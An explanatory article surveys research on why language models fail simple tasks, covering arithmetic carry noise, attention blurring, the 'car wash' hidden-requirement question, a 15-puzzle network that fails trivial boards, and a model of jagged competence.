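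In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into separate groups, each computing the sum for a different period. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the internal values for 6 + 8 into a different question about months, the model typically answered "February". Rules memorised separately for each subject would not transfer like this, so the result favours a shared procedure, at least for small numbers in this model.

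The month questions also show that a correct sum can be lost later in the network. With offsets of up to twelve months, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the count ran past December. With longer offsets, it failed questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal values from such failed questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases, which shows that it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Datta and colleagues found that correct letter counts can also be lost late in the network.

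This explanation is still incomplete, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### A carry that is not a whole number

If a model computes the last digit reliably but the sum's size only roughly, many of its mistakes should be off by exactly ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

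A person whose answer is ten too low has usually forgotten to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J's answers that were ten too low came mostly from sums whose last digits add up to ten or more, and found that they did not. Instead, the model's scores for the possible answers rose and fell with a period of ten, so 85 and 105 also scored highly when the correct answer was 95. The model was also slightly biased towards smaller numbers, which may explain why errors of minus ten were more common.

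Carrying does seem to matter in longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers in 10,000 problems. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

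carry potential = (total of the next column) / 10 + (total of the column after that) / 100 + …

The correct carry is the whole-number part of the potential. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. For 178 + 260 + 160, the totals are 19 and 8, so the potential is 1.98. The carry is again 1, but the potential is close to 2. If the model estimates it as 2.01, the model will carry 2 and write 698 instead of 598.

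If the estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate for a potential of 1.51 would almost never cross a whole-number boundary, while the estimate for 1.98 would cross one about a third of the time. Qwen's errors likewise clustered where the potential was close to a whole number and were rare in between.

This is a clear example of internal noise, with an estimation error that varies from sum to sum.

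Simple classifiers could often decode the correct digit from Qwen's internal values even when the model wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used this to build a check that compares the decoded column total and carry potential, and corrects the digit when they disagree. The check recovered a significant share of the lost accuracy, which supports their account better than the error pattern alone. The source of the noise is less certain, but they suggest that attention spreads too thinly over long inputs, and that the model packs too many quantities into the same internal values to represent each one precisely.

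GPT-J and Qwen may fail differently because they write numbers differently. GPT-J produces a sum such as 95 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to carry between. *Close enough?* (2026) investigates whether noisy carries also cause the errors in multiplication, which can be broken down into repeated additions.

A transformer can add exactly. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small one, trained only on addition, whose workings the researchers verified in full. Nothing in the transformer design therefore requires general models to be inexact. They are probably inexact because they learn addition as one small part of predicting all kinds of text.

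### Why 9.11 can look larger than 9.8

In 2024 many chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. As a decimal it is smaller, because 9.8 equals 9.80. But 9.11 comes after 9.8 in other text, such as software versions, numbered sections, dates and Bible verses. A model learns all of these uses from the same symbols. If many small influences add up to its answer, some of them can come from version numbers or dates instead of decimals.

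Transluce, a non-profit research lab, investigated the mistake in a Llama model in 2024 with a tool that groups active neurons by topic. The groups included neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model answered correctly. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce, a letter from the founders* reported using the same tool on a letter-counting question. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's, and the active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model answered two.

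Both cases are suggestive, but picking neurons after seeing a wrong answer, and stopping when the answer changes, can mislead an experimenter. When two answers have nearly equal scores, suppressing almost any group of neurons might change which one ranks higher. Nikankin and colleagues guarded against this in their arithmetic tests by also disabling neurons that should have been irrelevant. The reader's report has no such comparison and is based on one question.

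Features can also favour conflicting outputs when the model answers correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku is given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows and route the 9 into that step, and the model answers 27. In the 9.11 mistake, the features for the right context may have been too weak.

### How attention blurs a sharp choice

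To add two numbers, a model has to pick out the right digits from everything else in its input. It does this with attention. For each token, an attention head (one of many units that work in parallel) compares a query, which encodes what information is wanted, with a key for every token so far. Each comparison produces a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

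weight of item i = exp(score of i / θ) / sum of exp(score / θ) over all items

Here exp is the exponential function and θ is a temperature, usually 1. The head outputs the average of the information from all the tokens, using these weights. Since exp is never zero, every token contributes at least a little.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that these small contributions must eventually outweigh the relevant token. When the small open model Gemma 2B was given a file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7. Suppose the right item scores 5.7 and holds the digit 9, while the others all score 0 and hold digits that average 4.5. Before scaling, the right item has a weight of exp(5.7), or about 300, and each of the others has a weight of 1.

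| Number of items | Weight on the right item | Value the head reads |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 8.8 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 6.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 4.8 |

Rounding still gives 9 with 16 items but gives 7 with 256, even though the head has scored every item correctly. With n items, no item's weight can exceed exp(gap / θ) / n. The proof shows that the gap is bounded in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and fixed weights, so every weight shrinks towards zero as n increases.

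Some attention heads blur at shorter input lengths than others. The largest gap in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a head with that gap could put more than 99% of its weight on one item among 16,384. In a sum of a few dozen digits, the blurring should be slight for a sharp head and noticeable for an average one. The proof also assumes that attention covers the whole input, so it doesn't apply to designs that restrict each head to a small window.

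Veličković and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was 98.6% accurate on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering θ when the weights were spread out raised accuracy on 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Setting θ to zero would make the head choose only the highest-scoring item, but on large sets that is sometimes the wrong one. θ is separate from the sampling temperature, so setting the sampling temperature to zero does not sharpen attention.

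### What a calculator can take over

For explicit arithmetic, errors in a model's internal addition largely don't matter in practice, because the model can pass its sums to a calculator or write a short program. A program adds three ten-digit numbers without any carry noise, and a model that has one available should use it.

But a model can hand a sum to a program only if it recognises that one is needed, and much arithmetic appears without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's features for "6 plus 9" were active in tables of costs, astronomical records and academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The citation contained no request for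 a calculation, and a model that called a program at every such point would be very slow.

The model must also choose the right numbers and copy them correctly, using the same attention that becomes less precise over long inputs. It must work out what the numbers mean, too. A calculator will correctly report that 9.8 is larger than 9.11, but if the user wants to know which version of a program is newer, the answer is 9.11.

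## The car wash question: when a requirement is treated as one consideration among several

In the car wash question, a car needs washing, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the owner asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, whatever the distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. Many language models reply that 100 metres is a short distance and recommend walking.

The car wash question spread from a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026. The poster had asked four chatbots, giving the distance as 50 metres, and all four recommended walking. Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a larger test by the software company Opper, in which each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Over ten tries, five models chose to drive every time and 33 never did.

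People also get the question wrong. Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5% correctly said drive. OpenAI's GPT-5 said drive in seven of its ten tries. Ten tries are too few to rank it against people, because a model with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly score seven.

Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. On its single try, Perplexity's model Sonar argued that walking burns calories, that producing the food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In all ten later tries, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

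*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) shows how a system that follows explicit rules would reach the answer. The system works backwards from the goal. Washing the car requires a car wash, and the car must be in the same place as the car wash. The car is with its owner, not at the car wash, so any plan that achieves the goal has to move the car. The distance plays no part in the derivation. A requirement like this rules out any option that doesn't meet it, whereas an ordinary consideration, such as the cost of fuel, only makes an option less attractive.

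### The preference for walking, in numbers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether models treat the car's location as a requirement or as an ordinary consideration. They studied seven openly available models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three situations: a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away for a car that needs fuel, and a tyre shop 80 metres away for a car with a flat tyre. Each situation had six wordings, which made 18 prompts per model. The models wrote no reasoning. The researchers made them answer at once and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive", using the log-odds:

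log-odds of walking = ln(P(walk) / P(drive))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable, a positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. Each unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so a score of +2.2 means "walk" is nine times as probable as "drive". Log-odds are convenient because influences that multiply the ratio become numbers that add. If the model treats the need to wash the car as one more consideration, that need should subtract a fixed amount from the score.

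Six of the seven models preferred walking in every wording of the car wash question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and at +13.8 "walk" is about a million times as probable as "drive". Across the three situations, these six models got only 9 of 108 prompts right, all of them about petrol or tyres. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, with 16 of 18 right. (The tyre question is a weaker test than the other two, because driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel. Elsewhere in the study, Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition fails.)

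The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and also asked about going to a coffee shop, where the car doesn't matter and walking is sensible for short trips. The car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, with a correlation between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model. If the need to have the car there settled the question, the car wash score would have been negative at every distance and would hardly have changed.

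| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which "drive" wins for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
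| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

In Qwen3-32B, the need to wash the car lowers the score by 2.9 on average, which multiplies the odds of driving by about 18. But a short distance raises the score by more, so the model still recommends walking. When the car wash is 2 kilometres away, the model recommends driving, mostly because of the distance.

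The need to wash the car carries no more weight in GPT-OSS-120B's answers than in those of several models that fail. GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right because it has only a slight bias towards walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need carries the most weight in Qwen3-4B's answers, yet that model gets every wording of the car wash question wrong. A test that only counted right answers would have ranked these two models in the wrong order on how much the car's location affects their answers.

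The difference between the two curves is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-4B it is 13.9 at 10 metres and 10.1 on average. A high correlation shows that the curves have a similar shape, but the gap between them can still vary. The scores describe how the answer depends on the question, but do not show which parts of the network produce the answer.

A model that treats a requirement as one consideration among several can still choose correctly if it gives the requirement enough weight. In another test, Li and colleagues offered a cheaper shop that did not provide the service the user needed, and varied its price. Five of six models chose the right shop at every price, although their preference still shifted as the price changed. In the car wash question, these models give the car's location too little weight to outweigh such a short distance.

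### Changing the errand

Suppose the owner is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car can stay at home, so walking is sensible. A model that understands the original question should change its answer, while a model that has merely learned to recommend driving will still recommend it. Most tests of hidden requirements include only questions in which the requirement applies, so both models get full marks.

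Li and colleagues built a set of 100 matched pairs, called CORE-100, to tell these models apart. The two versions of each question differ by a few words that add or remove the requirement. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in both versions. Ten models then answered every question seven times. The main score, selectivity, is a difference between two probabilities:

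selectivity = P(action the requirement calls for, when it applies) − P(same action, when it doesn't)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always chooses the cautious action scores 0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, but it chose the same action in 18% of cases where the requirement was absent, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, from rates of 92% and 31%. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88, and the human judges scored 0.87. The comparison favours the human judges, because the researchers had used their judgements to select the questions.

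All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake when it graded other models' answers. When its instructions described the requirement from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered version as wrong. When the instructions left the requirement out, it marked all 96 correctly.

The models most often missed requirements in questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on the 16 questions of this kind and at least 92% of the time on every other kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, while GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

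GPT-OSS-120B, the exception in the log-odds test, got 48% on these 16 questions. In Wunderlich's test, it chose to drive to the car wash in one of ten tries. The tests differed in wording and in whether the model wrote anything before choosing. Differences this small can change a model's answer when its preference is nearly balanced, so its success on one prompt is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

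### Numbers that invite a calculation

Details other than distance can also draw a model away from what a task requires. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this general tendency salience bias. They wrote 1,145 requests that look like planning problems full of quantities but ask for something impossible. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A correct reply points out that the request is impossible and doesn't supply a plan.

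Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. These rates do not show how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had failed and, when it passed, rewrote the request to make the problem harder to spot. Models did worse on requests with more numbers, which fits the idea that numbers prompt them to calculate, although longer requests may also be harder for other reasons.

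Some replies mentioned the problem but gave the plan anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 44.0% of requests and refused with a sound explanation in 27.1%. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after noticing a trap, but this figure excludes the cases in which it noticed and refused. With those included, the rate is a little over half.

They argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it during the task. They tested this on the cases in which four models had noticed a problem but still complied. When they revealed the trap or asked about the underlying fact on its own, more than 90% of the replies became correct. The result is convincing for these cases, but it was likely from the start because the models had already mentioned the problem once. It doesn't show that a model that never noticed the problem also had the knowledge.

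Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible raised the scores of both models they tried it on. But every request in their set contained a trap, so an instruction that made a model treat every request as suspect would raise its score just as well. Only matched requests without a trap could show whether the instruction also makes models doubt requests that have nothing wrong with them.

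### Stating the goal before the answer

If a model underweights the purpose of the trip, making it write the purpose down might help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the 100-metre question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. Adding STAR, a job-interview framework that requires an answer to give the situation, task, action and result in that order, raised its success to 17 out of 20.

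The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in all three wrong answers it had described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written a sentence about moving the car, "drive" is a natural continuation.

Supplying facts without the STAR framework helped less. When the instructions gave the owner's name, the car's model and its position in the driveway, the success rate was 30%. The language model could have inferred from these facts that the car was at home, but it still usually recommended walking. With both the framework and the facts, it answered correctly 19 times out of 20.

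In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up published two weeks later, Jo (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same short instructions, about ten lines long, it answered correctly in all 100 tries. Jo then placed the STAR framework inside the instructions of a real interview coaching product, which were more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

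Jo explains the result by the order in which the model wrote its conclusion and its reasoning. The long instructions told the model to lead with specifics and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, which encouraged it to give its conclusion first. One answer from a separate trial began "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. The reasoning came too late to affect the opening answer, as did Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

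This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long instructions also told the model to play a job candidate and included a personal history and many rules about numbers. Jo did not run the obvious test of moving the framework to a different place and keeping everything else the same. The samples are also small. With 17 successes in 20 tries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The gap between 100% and 0–30% is much too large to be chance, but both studies used only one question and one family of models.

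It is also unclear whether the framework improves the model's judgement or only pushes it towards driving, because Jo never asked about an errand for which walking was right. Li and colleagues tested four models on their matched pairs with three similar instructions, which were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, only telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps reliably increased selectivity, by 0.04. Listing the necessary conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because it applied more requirements that weren't there.

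These results are consistent with Jo's. Most of the four models already recognised nearly all the real requirements in the pairs, so they had little room to improve, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 began at zero. A prompt can correct a particular oversight without making a model better at telling when a requirement applies.

Reasoning models often do better without any such prompt. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* that the models that failed were typically small or had thinking switched off. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) tested the GPT models in OpenAI's consumer app in May 2026. All of them failed with thinking off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on, though he ran each setting only once. With thinking off, four of the models gave the same wrong answer word for word, so their failures probably share a cause.

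More thinking did not always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 concluded that the car had to be at the car wash, but then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". By May, it still treated the question as a riddle but kept the correct answer.

### Earlier tests with altered problems

Researchers were changing the details of simple problems well before the car wash question. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues used one short puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. They varied the two numbers and the wording, and asked each version many times. Most models of the time usually failed. Even the better ones could do well with one pair of numbers and badly with another, although the reasoning needed was the same.

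Like the car wash question, the puzzle depends on an unstated fact. It resembles ordinary arithmetic problems about families, and a model that relies on that resemblance repeats the number of sisters given in the question.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test. Scores varied from version to version, and most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns they have seen instead of reasoning formally.

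The variation between tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the names and numbers. On tests of 100 questions, its score will have a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points. Among 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically differ by more than ten points through chance alone. A small drop from the original questions to the new ones needs the same caution, especially for a model whose errors come from arithmetic, because any new version with larger numbers is a harder sum. An experimenter has to compare the drop with the variation expected by chance, and check that the numbers are of similar size.

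In another part of the study, the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy across the models fell by up to 65%, far more than sampling could produce. A sceptic can reply that nearly every number in a school problem has a use, so a pupil might subtract the five too. Even so, letting an irrelevant detail change the answer is the opposite of the car wash error, in which a detail that should settle the answer only shifts it.

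GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Kelly and colleagues' families of four questions shows that the strongest current models handle most alterations of this kind. Both 2024 studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their failure rates don't apply to language models in general.

### Whether fame fixes a question

A later success is hard to interpret once a failure becomes famous, as with the letters in "strawberry". Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that people could no longer reproduce the car wash failure because the examples were on Reddit and had "been learned".

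OpenAI announced in spring 2026 that ChatGPT could now answer both the car wash question and the question about the letters in "strawberry". A 9to5Google reporter found that it answered both correctly. When a TechRadar reporter tried the car wash question, GPT-5.5 still advised walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini and Grok answered that the car had to come too. Informal tests like these can easily give different results, because the settings may differ and the answers are sampled. TechRadar also reported that users could still make ChatGPT fail by replacing "strawberry" with "cranberry", as one would expect if it had learned the answer to one question without getting better at counting letters.

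This explanation can't account for the five models that were right ten times out of ten, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Wunderlich published his results four days after the question appeared on Mastodon, too soon for developers to have trained new models on it. Claude Opus 4.6 also answered all 16 related questions in CORE-100 correctly, so its success isn't limited to the car wash question. But another of the five was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times out of ten. A model can answer this question correctly because it has only a weak preference for walking, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the log-odds test.

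Later models could have learned the answer, the general principle, or both. Changing the errand helps separate these possibilities. A model that had memorised "car wash, so drive" should also say drive when the owner only wants a gift card, and should fail when the object is not a car. Li and colleagues found no sign that the car wash question's fame had caused much of the first error by July 2026. The ten models applied an absent requirement in 19% of questions about an object's location, and in 21% to 28% of questions of other kinds, which had never gone viral. The second error remained common in several models, as the question about new tyres shows.

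The newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are both from April 2026, and they failed about half of Wu and colleagues' deliberately difficult requests. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the original question correctly in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, explaining that walking would leave the dirty car at home, but this is a single answer, and the question may have been in its training data. In another, undated poll by Opper, 36 of 49 models recommended walking. None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. For models this strong, a new pair of questions about an errand that people haven't joked about online would be better evidence than repeating the car wash question.

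## The 15 puzzle: a model that solves hard boards and fails the easiest

When a model fails an easy question, outsiders can rarely check whether its training data contained anything similar. Bhatia avoided this problem in September 2026 by training a small language model from scratch on data he generated himself. The model learned only the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. A player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty square until the numbers run in order from 1 to 15.

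### Training on a million solutions

Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens list the starting board. Each token after that names the tile that moves, and the full stop marks the puzzle as solved. He generated a million random boards, had a "teacher" program solve them step by step, and wrote out every move. He then trained a GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in these sentences. The data contained no description of the goal or the rules.

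Before training, most of the network's moves were physically impossible. After training, Bhatia gave it 3,000 new random boards and always took the most probable token. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them, solved two more by a different route, and failed on the other two. One of the solutions he shows is 88 moves long.

He then gave it a board one move away from solved. The network made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It should have written a full stop at once when given an already solved board, but it failed in the same way. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

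Noise in each step can't explain why the network fails the shortest puzzles. In the cipher task, errors built up as the work got longer, but here the failures come when the work is shortest. The network solved 2,998 of 3,000 boards, at around 88 moves each, so it must get each move right more than 99.999% of the time. At that rate, noise would spoil a one-move puzzle less than once in 100,000 tries. The error is systematic, and its cause must lie in what the network learned.

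### Why random boards are almost never easy

There are 16! ways to arrange fifteen tiles and an empty square. Sliding the tiles can reach only half of them, or 10,461,394,944,000 boards, because no sequence of moves can swap two tiles and leave everything else in place.

Very few of these boards are close to the solution. In the solved board the empty square is in a corner and has two neighbours, so only two boards are one move away. Each further step adds roughly twice as many new boards as the one before, since the empty square has three neighbours on average and moving it to one of them undoes the last move. Twenty doublings give a few million boards, out of more than ten trillion. Bhatia puts the chance that a random board is within 20 moves of the solution at about one in three million. Most boards need at least 30 moves.

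The expected number of boards from this easy region in a million random boards is therefore a third, so there is about a 72% chance that the training set contained none. The chance that it included the solved board or either of its two neighbours is about one in 3.5 million.

Bhatia also drew the 3,000 test boards at random, so they too almost certainly included no easy boards. The network would have scored 99.9% whether or not it could solve easy boards.

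Memorised solutions can't explain the successes. The training boards made up about 0.00001% of all boards, so the chance that any of the 3,000 test boards was among them is about one in 3,500. The network could still have memorised smaller patterns, such as how to move one tile into place past a particular neighbour. If so, the patterns combine well enough to reproduce the teacher's moves for dozens of steps, much as many partial rules combine to give a correct sum in the addition studies.

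Every training sentence passes through a board one move from solved just before its full stop, so the network was trained on that last move a million times. But no sentence began there, and the full stop probably never came straight after the sixteenth token. If the network worked out the current board at every step and chose its move from that board alone, the easiest puzzle would be no harder than the end of a long game. The network's failure suggests that it also relies on something else, perhaps how far along the sentence it is. Researchers would have to trace its internal values to find out.

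### How far a tiny network speaks for large ones

The experiment shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on one range of examples and fail completely on another, even when the second range looks trivial to a person. It doesn't show that language models in general are bad at easy puzzles, since Bhatia could probably fix this failure by starting some training puzzles from the solved board and scrambling them by zero to eighty moves.

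Large models train on text that people wrote, and people often write about easy cases. For example, 2 + 2 appears online far more often than any particular ten-digit sum. A large model is therefore unlikely to have gaps in easy cases merely because those cases are rare. It may have gaps where something is too obvious to write down, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, or where a version of a task is uncommon, as with most cipher shifts.

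Unlike Bhatia's network, a large model has also been trained on explanations of what puzzles are for, and it can write down the board after each move or run a program that rejects impossible boards. Broader training adds examples and alternative ways to reach an answer, so a gap in one doesn't have to cause a failure.

More capable systems with narrow training have failed in similar ways. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* describes Go positions that a relative newcomer would win against but that would easily defeat a program trained by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's Alpha series was. Brodsky, in *How smart is machine intelligence?*, reported on language models that gave good directions through New York City but failed badly when a route needed a simple detour. In both cases, the systems did well in situations common in their training and badly in rare ones.

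The leading general models fail on much narrower sets of easy problems than Bhatia's network, which does badly across a whole region of easy boards. They usually fail one version of a question and solve closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues found that eleven of the twelve best models could solve at least one question in each of their 136 families of elementary questions. The other, Claude Opus 5.5, solved none of the questions in one family.

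Broader training still requires someone to know what is missing. Anyone can list the 15 puzzle's boards and see which ones a random sample leaves out, but it is impossible to list every question people might ask a chatbot.

### A quantity learned only where it is needed

Besides gaps in the training data, uneven performance may also come from a network learning an intermediate quantity well enough for most purposes but not all. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested this on an artificial task with known intermediate values, using small recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time.

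Each board in the task places four weights in five slots. The total in slot 1 counts as low, neutral or high. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a neutral total leaves it as it was. The network has to predict the next board's category, and the mode sets the probability of each category. From each board, the network needs only the category of the slot-1 total to predict well.

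After the networks were trained on the predictions alone, a simple classifier could read the slot-1 total from a network's internal values on 97–98% of boards. For the other slots, the classifier's success rate fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% afterwards. The networks' average error was tiny, but on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, their predictions were about as wrong as they would be with the mode reversed.

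In a later round of training, three networks misclassified 473 boards between them. In 433 of these, the slot-1 total was at or next to a boundary between categories, although such boards made up only 930 of the 24,435 possible ones. A slightly inexact total changes the answer only when it is close to a boundary. The small Qwen model's carrying errors clustered near whole numbers in the same way.

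Extra training on boards near the boundaries did not consistently fix the problem. Tsiokos also trained networks to output the totals, then fed those outputs into the prediction. With identical training data, this cut the number of boards in the wrong category by a factor of 1.3 to 17, so gaps in the data can't be the whole explanation here. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single author, networks of about 40,000 parameters and three training runs per condition. Some failures also remain unexplained even when the network receives exact totals.

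### Known points and the gaps between them

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out what uneven coverage would mean for a model's users. Gans places every possible question along a line, with similar questions close together, and plots the correct answer to each as a height. Gans assumes that the resulting curve is a Brownian motion, a rough, random path on which the difference in height between two points has a variance equal to the distance between them along the line.

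The model knows the exact height at some scattered points. Between two neighbouring known points it draws a straight line, which is the best guess available. If those points are at a and b, the expected squared error for a question at x is

error at x = (x − a) × (b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at both known points and largest halfway between them, where it is a quarter of the gap's length. A gap of length 2 has an error of 0.5 in the middle, and a gap of length 8 has an error of 2. Averaged over all positions in a gap, the error is one sixth of the length.

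A question asked at random tends to fall in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

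The general formula follows from the same weighting. A random question falls in a gap with a probability proportional to the gap's length, so each length X counts X times in the average:

average gap around a random question = E[X²] / E[X] = mean gap + variance of gaps / mean gap

E is the average over gaps. Variance is never negative, so this figure is at least as large as the mean gap, and the two are equal only when all the gaps are the same length. For the bridge, the mean is 5 and the variance is 9, which gives 5 + 9/5 = 6.8.

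In the main case, Gans scatters the known points at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The gaps have a mean of 1/λ and a variance of 1/λ², so the gap around a random question averages 2/λ, twice the mean gap. The average error is a sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ).

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with a higher λ. Doubling λ halves the average error, but the gaps stay just as uneven, because they all shrink in proportion. With twice as many pylons, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and a person still spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones. Spacing the same number of points evenly would also halve the average error of the random arrangement, to 1/(6λ).

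Two successive OpenAI models offer a rough comparison. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra got 3.2% of single answers wrong and GPT-6.2 Astra 2.2%, a fall of about a third. On the strict score, which requires sixteen right answers in a row, the shortfall fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated in fewer families of questions. Error fell without becoming more even, as Gans would expect. However, the margins of error on the two strict scores overlap, and the benchmark wasn't designed to test this theory.

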